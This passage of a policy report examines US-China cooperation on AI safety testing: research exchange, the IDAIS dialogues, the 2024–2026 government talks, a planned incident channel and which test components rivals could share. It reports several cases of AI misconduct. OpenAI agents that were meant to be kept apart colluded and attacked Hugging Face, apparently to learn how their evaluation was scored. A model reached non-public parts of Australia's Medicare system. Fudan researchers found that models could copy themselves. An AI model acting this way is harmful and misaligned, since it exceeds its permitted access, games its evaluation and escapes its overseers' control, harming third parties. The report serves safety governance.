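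Thirteen cases can't settle the matter. Even if each column had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations and only 13 cases. The cases also aren't independent, because the United States is central to most of them and several involve the same governments in the same years. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

These cases are also a skewed sample. Historians write about smallpox because the campaign worked and about the laboratory exchanges because they ended in a spy scandal. Proposals that officials quietly rejected, or exchanges that faded unnoticed, are much less likely to appear in a list like this one. Readers can therefore use the table to see what to look for in an AI agreement, but not to calculate the odds that one would last.

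## Does AI safety research cross the divide without a government agreement?

A good deal of AI safety research crosses the divide without a government agreement, because much of it is public. American and Chinese scientists read each other's papers, experiment on each other's open-weight models and sometimes write together. They mostly share methods and general findings, and much less information about particular models or accidents.

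### How often researchers from the two countries write together

Joint US-Chinese papers are a small part of leading AI research. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* examined the papers at the December 2025 NeurIPS, one of the field's top conferences. Of 5,290 papers, 141 (2.7%) had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) a year earlier. The reporter searched the author lists with an AI coding tool and checked as many results as he could by hand, so the figures are approximate.

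Studies of much larger collections of papers show the two countries moving apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, before a period they call "strategic bifurcation". *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared the links between countries with those expected by chance and found that the United States and China have long been growing more separate in both co-authorship and citations.

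These results don't contradict WIRED's. The two countries write so many of the world's AI papers that they would produce many joint ones even if researchers chose partners at random, so the number of joint papers can be large and still be lower than random choice would produce.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, although their data exclude 2023 and 2024 as incomplete. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author. The ranking depends on what counts as safety. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 13 papers by American and Chinese authors, compared with 29 by American and British authors.

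ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* roughly estimates how much each country contributes to AI safety research. ETO, a research data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find safety papers under a very broad definition. The model found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, of which 30% had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. The count leaves out papers published only in Chinese, so it probably understates China's share.

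China's output has since grown quickly. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that selected conferences accepted 812 Chinese and 394 American papers on responsible AI in 2025. In 2024, the United States led by 788 to 322. "Responsible AI" covers subjects such as bias as well as the dangers that safety institutes test for, and China now publishes more AI papers of every kind. But American safety researchers clearly have more Chinese work to read than they did a few years ago.

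Personal ties also matter. In a sample of 675 leading researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019, used by the Carnegie Endowment, 100 had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Many such researchers have former teachers and classmates in China, and can stay in touch with them without an official programme.

### Three methods that crossed

Researchers can use published ideas without a co-author from the other country, so counts of joint papers miss most of the exchange. In WIRED's sample, 106 papers with Chinese authors relied on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and 63 papers with American authors used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Safety methods have spread in much the same way.

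Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) in 2017. People choose the better of two answers, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that score well. The method is now common in both countries. In 2023 a team at Peking University published a variant called Safe RLHF. The most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful, so the team had people judge helpfulness and harm separately. It trained a scoring model for each, then trained the main model to score higher on helpfulness while keeping its average harm score below a set limit.

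The team tested this on Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had built from a Meta model, and released its code and data. So researchers in Beijing adapted an American and British method and made their version available for anyone to use. It is much harder to tell whether any company uses that version in a product.

**Risk frameworks with capability thresholds** took a similar path. From 2023, American developers published documents that name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model reaches them. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework of this kind in July 2025. It adds an early-warning "yellow line" below the "red line" that marks unacceptable risk. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one past the red line should not go ahead.

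The laboratory has applied the framework to recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers use the framework, but weaker evidence that a Chinese company would hold back a profitable model because of it. American thresholds aren't fixed either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed a threshold.

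**Tests for self-replication** have passed between Chinese and Western researchers in both directions. OpenAI and Google had tested whether their models could copy themselves and reported a low risk. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai said they had followed the companies' approach with two weaker open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. After they added software that let the models plan and use tools, Meta's model made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's did so in 90%.

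The results may differ largely because of elicitation. Casper and Mindermann cite the Fudan work alongside Western studies as early evidence about one ability an AI would need to escape control. They add that such results don't show current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Western findings probably reach Chinese officials as well. TC260's Framework 3.0 mentions resistance to shutdown and deliberate underperformance on tests, and Western researchers had already published on both.

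### What the unofficial dialogues ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West, who sign a joint statement after each meeting. The first statement is dated 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises four of the statements.

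| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between states for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them |
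| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, with monitoring before and after release; red lines that outsiders can verify, backed by an international body |

The Shanghai text would make evaluations compulsory, which goes well beyond what governments agreed on testing in 2023. Its signatories include not only professors but also people involved in building or regulating AI, such as a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, a senior figure at a Chinese government research academy, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

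**A signature is weak evidence of a change in practice**, though. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. Two years later his company, by then called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, whose safeguards were patchy in CAISI's tests. The model may not cross the red line on cyberattacks, but signing evidently didn't lead the company to build strong safeguards. American companies have built models that are even better at cyberattacks.

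The scientists presented their Beijing and Shanghai proposals to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS says the officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing text, though its organisers have an interest in saying so. TC260 added a principle on loss of control to its guidance in September 2025. The dialogues may have contributed to that, but the timing alone doesn't establish who persuaded whom.

The Singapore Consensus, which comes from a conference that Singapore's government hosts, covers research priorities rather than policy. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), already had sections on audits, benchmarks and secure infrastructure for evaluations. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, in July 2026. They included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in their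 individual capacities. A member of UK AISI also contributed, but nobody from CAISI did.

The 2026 text calls for secure access for outside testers, ideally through "double-blind" tests in which the tester can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the questions. The text also calls for testers to record how they set up the model and tried to bring out its abilities, which would help two institutes find out why their scores differ. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge an "implementation gap" between the secure testing that is already possible and what companies allow.

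The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, assesses evidence and doesn't propose policies. Twenty-nine countries and three international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The people it credits include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua cites the report's findings on cyberattacks and biological risks to argue that the two countries should discuss safety testing.

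Xiao's institute has held talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, reports that private foundations pay for the talks. The talks' most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, which the two institutions published in 2024 and updated in January 2026.

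A glossary is useful because *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security". Li complains that nothing brings these definitions into NIST's work on standards. He thinks the experts who attend such talks mostly work in different professional circles from the people who advise Congress on AI. In China the experts are closer to the state, which helps them influence policy but makes some Western colleagues wonder whether they can speak freely.

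### What stands in the way

Research security rules are the first formal obstacle. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics typically have to do several checks before working with a partner in a rival country. These include assessing whether others could misuse the research, looking for military links, comparing names with sanctions lists and consulting the US list of export-controlled items. Few of these checks deal with a particular technology, so a researcher who wants to compare jailbreak tests with a colleague in Shanghai gets little help in deciding which details are safe to share.

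The main science agreement between the US and China, as renewed in December 2024, excludes AI, according to Glitchwire's *The Numbers That Frame Everything*. Visa restrictions are another barrier. A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington associates with the Chinese military. Even researchers who can travel may decide that a joint project isn't worth the trouble.

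Fear of suspicion is harder to measure, because counts of co-authors miss the papers that nobody dared to start. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, led to charges against academics, and several of those cases collapsed. Glitchwire says that American investigations have discouraged scientific exchange and that Chinese researchers have sometimes withheld data, but it offers little evidence of the size of either effect. Still, even a low risk of prosecution can make scientists avoid a project, as the Wen Ho Lee affair showed at Los Alamos.

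Companies have their own reasons not to share safety research, and the dispute over distillation has added to them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that the White House memo on distillation called for government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence more closely. An employee of an American lab who discusses elicitation with a Chinese competitor could now look careless or worse.

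### Is publication enough?

There is a good case that AI safety research crosses the divide without a government agreement, at least for methods. A published paper reaches every laboratory at once, and neither government has to approve the exchange or pay for it. Publication also gives politicians less to attack than an official programme does. The Cox Report ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges within months, but no single decision in Washington or Beijing could stop people from reading each other's work. Li argues that research cooperation on AI survived the break between the governments because it had never depended on them. Where a developer publishes a model's weights, foreigners can also check the developer's claims themselves.

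The argument is much weaker for the information that safety testers most want. Institutes keep their best and most hazardous test questions private. Companies rarely have a reason to describe an accident that harmed no outsider. Casper and Mindermann call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority, which suggests that publication does not already provide it. Unreleased models are the hardest case, since the public may not know that a model exists, let alone what it did in testing.

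Papers also leave out much of the practical skill of testing. The Fudan team could follow the American companies' general approach to testing for self-replication, but it had to build its own software around the models, and it got very different results. Two institutes that could talk openly might have settled in a week whether the models or the software caused the difference.

Dong, of Tsinghua, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that even a sincere safety pledge does little to reassure Washington if no outsider has verified it. A paper that reports a company's tests of a closed model has the same weakness, because a rival can't repeat the tests to check the scores.

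## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI, and does it reach testing?

By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI, and to create a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They had not publicly agreed to anything about testing. The closest they came was on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. No Chinese official seems to have publicly confirmed this.

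### The talks of 2024

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

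The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The cyberspace regulator played a supporting role. Beijing seemed to treat AI partly as a way to steady its wider relationship with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks.

The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. Both governments called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Testing may have come up, since the Americans wanted to discuss risk and safety, but neither side announced a plan to work on it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

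After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI order a nuclear strike. The promise was probably easy to make, because neither government had much reason to want a machine in charge of its weapons. It covers only who can order a strike, so it doesn't extend to testing how AI models behave.

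The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times story, quotes someone who had urged the incoming administration to continue the talks but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. For the next year or so, the two governments' dealings on AI were mostly about chips.

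### How the talks restarted

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at hacking, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The discussions took place shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

Some Chinese experts had already asked for talks. AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* notes that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January for the official dialogue to resume. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February.

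On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House hadn't formally announced this, but Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed it in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, though it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol sounds more like protection against theft and misuse than testing.

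Opinion in Washington was divided, though not strictly along party lines. Semafor found that even some supporters of a channel were wary of trusting China, while other people thought talks could backfire.

By July, officials were planning a September session led by Bessent. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). An agreed definition would have been a useful first step towards testing, because the governments would need to know which models to test. Neither has announced one since.

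CISS, Tsinghua University's security institute, pointed out that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the talks and had left Washington to shape many of the proposed topics. If so, the United States was more likely than China to put testing on the agenda.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed both trade and AI in New York on 20 September. Before the meeting, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the talks as the first in Trump's second term to deal only with AI. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported the American view of the meeting, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

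The main results, none of which includes testing, came later that week, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

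Trump didn't want to share much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half. That is well above CAISI's estimates of six to eight months, although he may have been thinking of unreleased American systems.

### What Bessent said about testing

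Bessent was the first senior official of either government to publicly raise testing as a subject for these talks, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also hoped to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

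Bessent's remark is a fairly weak commitment, because he was describing what he expected to happen and named no date, institution or model. It is also unclear whose expectation it was. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) presents it as one that both sides shared. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) treats it as part of the American agenda and notes that China's summary of the September agreement did not list testing.

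"Best practices" could also mean very little. China's content standard is already public, and so is much of the allied testing network's work on methods. The two delegations could swap these documents and truthfully say that they had exchanged best practices. It would be far more useful for their testers to explain how they choose tasks or decide that a model has had enough attempts. Neither kind of exchange requires access to an American model, so both would be compatible with Trump's refusal to "open it up".

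Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) relayed the proposal to Chinese readers the next day in a report on the same dinner. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke there, and Phoenix quotes him on cooperation in trade and technology but not on testing. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports.

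Testing also had a supporter in the Chinese business press. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. His question goes further than Bessent's because it concerns companies' duties as well as methods. He was still proposing it two weeks after Bessent's speech and five days after the two presidents met, which suggests that nobody had settled it.

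### Shenzhen and the session due on 27 November

Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. They met there on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent reported only one new agreement on AI afterwards. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

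No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account contains no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

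If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more than the nuclear promise made in Lima but is much vaguer. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or each separate strike. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

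In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. This probably rules out an international body that could require tests or block a release. It doesn't obviously rule out an exchange of methods, which would leave each country's rules unchanged.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, which was their next chance to discuss testing. They were preparing for it through the trade consultations, meeting online and in person to discuss the agenda and who would attend. No public account of the session seems to have appeared. It may have been held confidentially or postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone discussed testing.

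### How the two governments described the same meetings

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Candid and constructive; the US raised misuse of AI, including by China | In-depth, professional and constructive; China objected to chip restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement at first; Trump and Bessent spoke in interviews of guardrails and best practices | The presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI |
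| New York, 20 September 2026 | Successful talks on trade and AI | Candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges within the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November; a channel for super intelligence incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November; a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

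The American and Chinese accounts of the Washington summit agree on almost everything except the name of the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China kept its usual term, though its Foreign Ministry said that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

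The difference in wording is probably branding, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Taken literally, though, it could affect what the channel covers. An "AI-related incident" might include an ordinary chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, while a "super intelligence incident" sounds like something only the most advanced systems could cause. If the two governments define the channel's scope in writing, that definition will matter much more than the label.

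In the accounts of Shenzhen, Bessent described a shared rule about military operations, while the Chinese side described a general aim. Both accounts can be accurate, since Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his ministry did not want to put in writing. But an American official who later accused China of breaking the rule would have no agreed text to cite.

### The incidents that made a channel urgent

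Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed what the governments might need to warn each other about. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had found no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records.

The attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face was more serious. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

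METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. A victim would have struggled to guess this. If the target had been a Chinese network, its defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers and might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. Tsinghua CISS sees the Hugging Face incident as a sign that steady communication between Washington and Beijing has become more important.

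Any such channel is also limited by how quickly a developer identifies its own agents. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the public knew about it, so even an honest government that passed on the news within the hour would have been too late to stop the attack. The news could still have helped a victim decide who was responsible and whether to retaliate.

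### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has explained what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche that uses Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. LaRoche argues that the United States and China need shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Otherwise, one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

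**Choosing a threshold** is difficult. A rule based on danger to another country, like the 1986 nuclear convention's, might cover the Australian incident, in which a model reached a foreign government's system but apparently did little damage. It might miss the attack on Hugging Face, because the developer and the victim were both based in the United States. A better rule would probably also depend on what the system did, such as escaping from a test environment or attacking a target that nobody had given it.

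A channel between two countries also leaves out most potential victims. Australia would have needed to hear about the Medicare incident before China did. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said warnings would go to anyone else.

To work quickly and accurately, an AI channel would need a contact point staffed around the clock, like those for nuclear accidents, with a technical expert available. An AI agent breaking into a defence contractor could be a matter for either this channel or the one under the planned military memorandum on crisis communication, so the two sides would have to know in advance which to use.

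The third gap is domestic. A government can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it. Bessent said in May that AI companies' cooperation with the US government had been entirely voluntary, and neither government's September announcement mentioned a duty for companies to report. Companies have good reasons to delay reporting. An American developer might fear lawsuits or a halt to its next release, and a Chinese developer that Washington has accused of distillation might fear giving US officials more evidence.

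Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, has suggested treating AI more like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. He spoke at a forum in Hong Kong after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays on 30 November calling for more caution, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong opposed a slowdown but saw no conflict between reporting and innovation. His proposal would suit the channel well because incident reports would give each government something to pass on. It might also appeal to officials in Washington who dislike limits on development, although Trump's objections to regulation would be an obstacle.

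Even a prompt warning may not be believed, because a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack would also want to call it an accident. Logs from the runaway system would be much better evidence, but they could reveal how capable the model was and which weaknesses it had used. The two sides would need to decide beforehand what evidence should come with a warning and who would examine it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting cooperation with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could delay even those.

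The channel comes closest to testing when an investigator receives a report about an escaped agent and has to judge whether the model could have done what the report describes, and whether it could do it again. This would be easier if the two governments had already compared their test methods, but the channel as announced doesn't require them to.

### Finance officials and the chip rule

Finance and trade officials now largely handle AI, which has some advantages. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, is much more senior than the diplomats who led China's team in Geneva. The trade talks also have a regular timetable and the attention of both presidents, who planned their fourth meeting of 2026 for the G20 summit in Miami in December. A separate group of AI experts would be easier to ignore or cancel.

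The US Treasury and China's trade team run the talks, but neither tests AI models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and China's cyberspace regulator is separate from its trade team. Either delegation can bring experts, but finance ministers usually measure success by whether they have an agreement to announce, while testers need long discussions about methods. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each country needs institutions that can evaluate models, define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to make an agreement last.

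A dispute over another subject could also harm the AI talks. The two governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so it was due to expire in January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too, much as China cancelled maritime safety talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. Trade officials could also use safety as a bargaining chip. China already raised export controls at the Geneva talks, and doing so will be even easier when the same officials handle both subjects.

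On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies can't buy the most powerful American chips, but they had been able to rent time on them in third countries. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the administration had curtailed this remote access. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence, though he said they had ordered few.

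Experts disagree about how such measures affect safety talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Triolo's warning that technical dialogue becomes harder when Washington publicly says China's progress depends on loopholes and illicit copying. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact.

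The events of November give Triolo's view limited support. The new restrictions didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later or discussing AI with him. But a conversation between presidents requires very little of China. In an exchange between testers, Chinese experts would have to explain their methods to a government that was working to limit their country's computing power. The session planned for 27 November would have been the first real evidence of whether they were willing to do that.

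It may be too early to judge the process, which Asia Society expects to take at least one or two years and to produce several overlapping arrangements instead of a single treaty. Asia Society suggests starting with risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and lists technical evaluation channels between expert bodies among the possible results.

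## Which parts of testing could rivals share, and under what arrangement?

The United States and China could share reporting formats, statistical methods, harmless test tasks and scores for released models at fairly low risk. They have good reason to withhold dangerous test questions, their best elicitation methods and the weights of closed models. The easiest first arrangement is probably for both countries to test the same open-weight model and compare scores, because neither would have to give the other access to anything new. The "best practices" that Bessent expects to exchange could include almost any of these, so the risk depends on which ones officials choose.

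### How Bucknall and colleagues compare the options

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together. The paper's 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and Scott Singer.

They consider three dangers of cooperation: it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They distinguish research that improves everyone's models equally from research that helps a rival catch up, because a leading state might accept the first but refuse the second. Sensitive information includes secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers may need to know a country's digital infrastructure in detail to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do. A partner could do harm by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software or by misusing shared computers.

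Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
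| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made. For example, checking a developer's claim to have used a particular dataset is verification, whereas trying to find out what data the developer used is assessment. The two sides can therefore agree beforehand on what to check, which makes verification fairly safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

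Verification still carries some risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips might also learn about its security systems. A partner who helps build a verification tool could hide a flaw that would let them fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals very little. But governments and companies could shape them to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors were largely responsible for pushing some telecommunications standards through an international body, and that China then enforced those standards on foreign companies, though they consider this the exception.

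Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for running tests. Some of the software is harmless enough to publish, and the British and Singaporean governments have both backed open testing tools. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them to build something dangerous.

Evaluations can be sensitive because weapons and cyber tests draw on specialist knowledge, and because elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities, can improve a product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers still use the technique, and developers have built the instruction into some reasoning models.

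### Objections and later work

The ratings cover risks but not benefits, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that the other side doesn't already know. The ratings are also judgements, and none is higher than "moderate". They are therefore a weak reason to avoid cooperation on evaluations, and Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend avoiding it.

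*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this work when discussing "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would want to share even with competitors. It compares this research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its examples include some risk evaluations as well as verification and risk management standards, so it is slightly more open to sharing evaluations than the work it cites. But it is not independent support, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents.

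In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, favors judging each technique separately. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. This is a simpler form of the break-even rule and has the same problem, since nobody can measure safety that precisely. Sheehan also warns that learning how to test for an ability is close to learning how to build it. If technical details seem too risky to share, he would have the two sides discuss their broader approach to testing instead. He thinks some future advances in testing may come from China, so the United States could also gain from an exchange.

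James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is more sceptical. When asked at a Brookings event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he preferred standards, principles and guidelines. His objection applies more strongly to verification than to protocols, because inspectors need an agreed rule or claim to check.

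### Rating the parts of an evaluation

"Evaluations" is too broad a category for a negotiator to use. It includes both harmless tests for biased answers and riskier tests of whether a model will help with a biological weapon. The table below rates each part of an evaluation against the three dangers. These ratings are judgements, and they are more detailed than anything in Bucknall and colleagues' paper.

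| Part | Advances capabilities | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm | Overall risk and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting formats | Low | Low | Low | **Low.** A blank form contains nothing about any model |
| Statistical methods | Low | Low | Low | **Low.** Textbooks and published papers already explain them |
| Harmless test tasks | Low to moderate | Low | Low | **Low.** A developer could train on them, but this would mostly spoil the test |
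| Dangerous task sets | Moderate | High | High | **High.** The answer key may explain how to carry out an attack |
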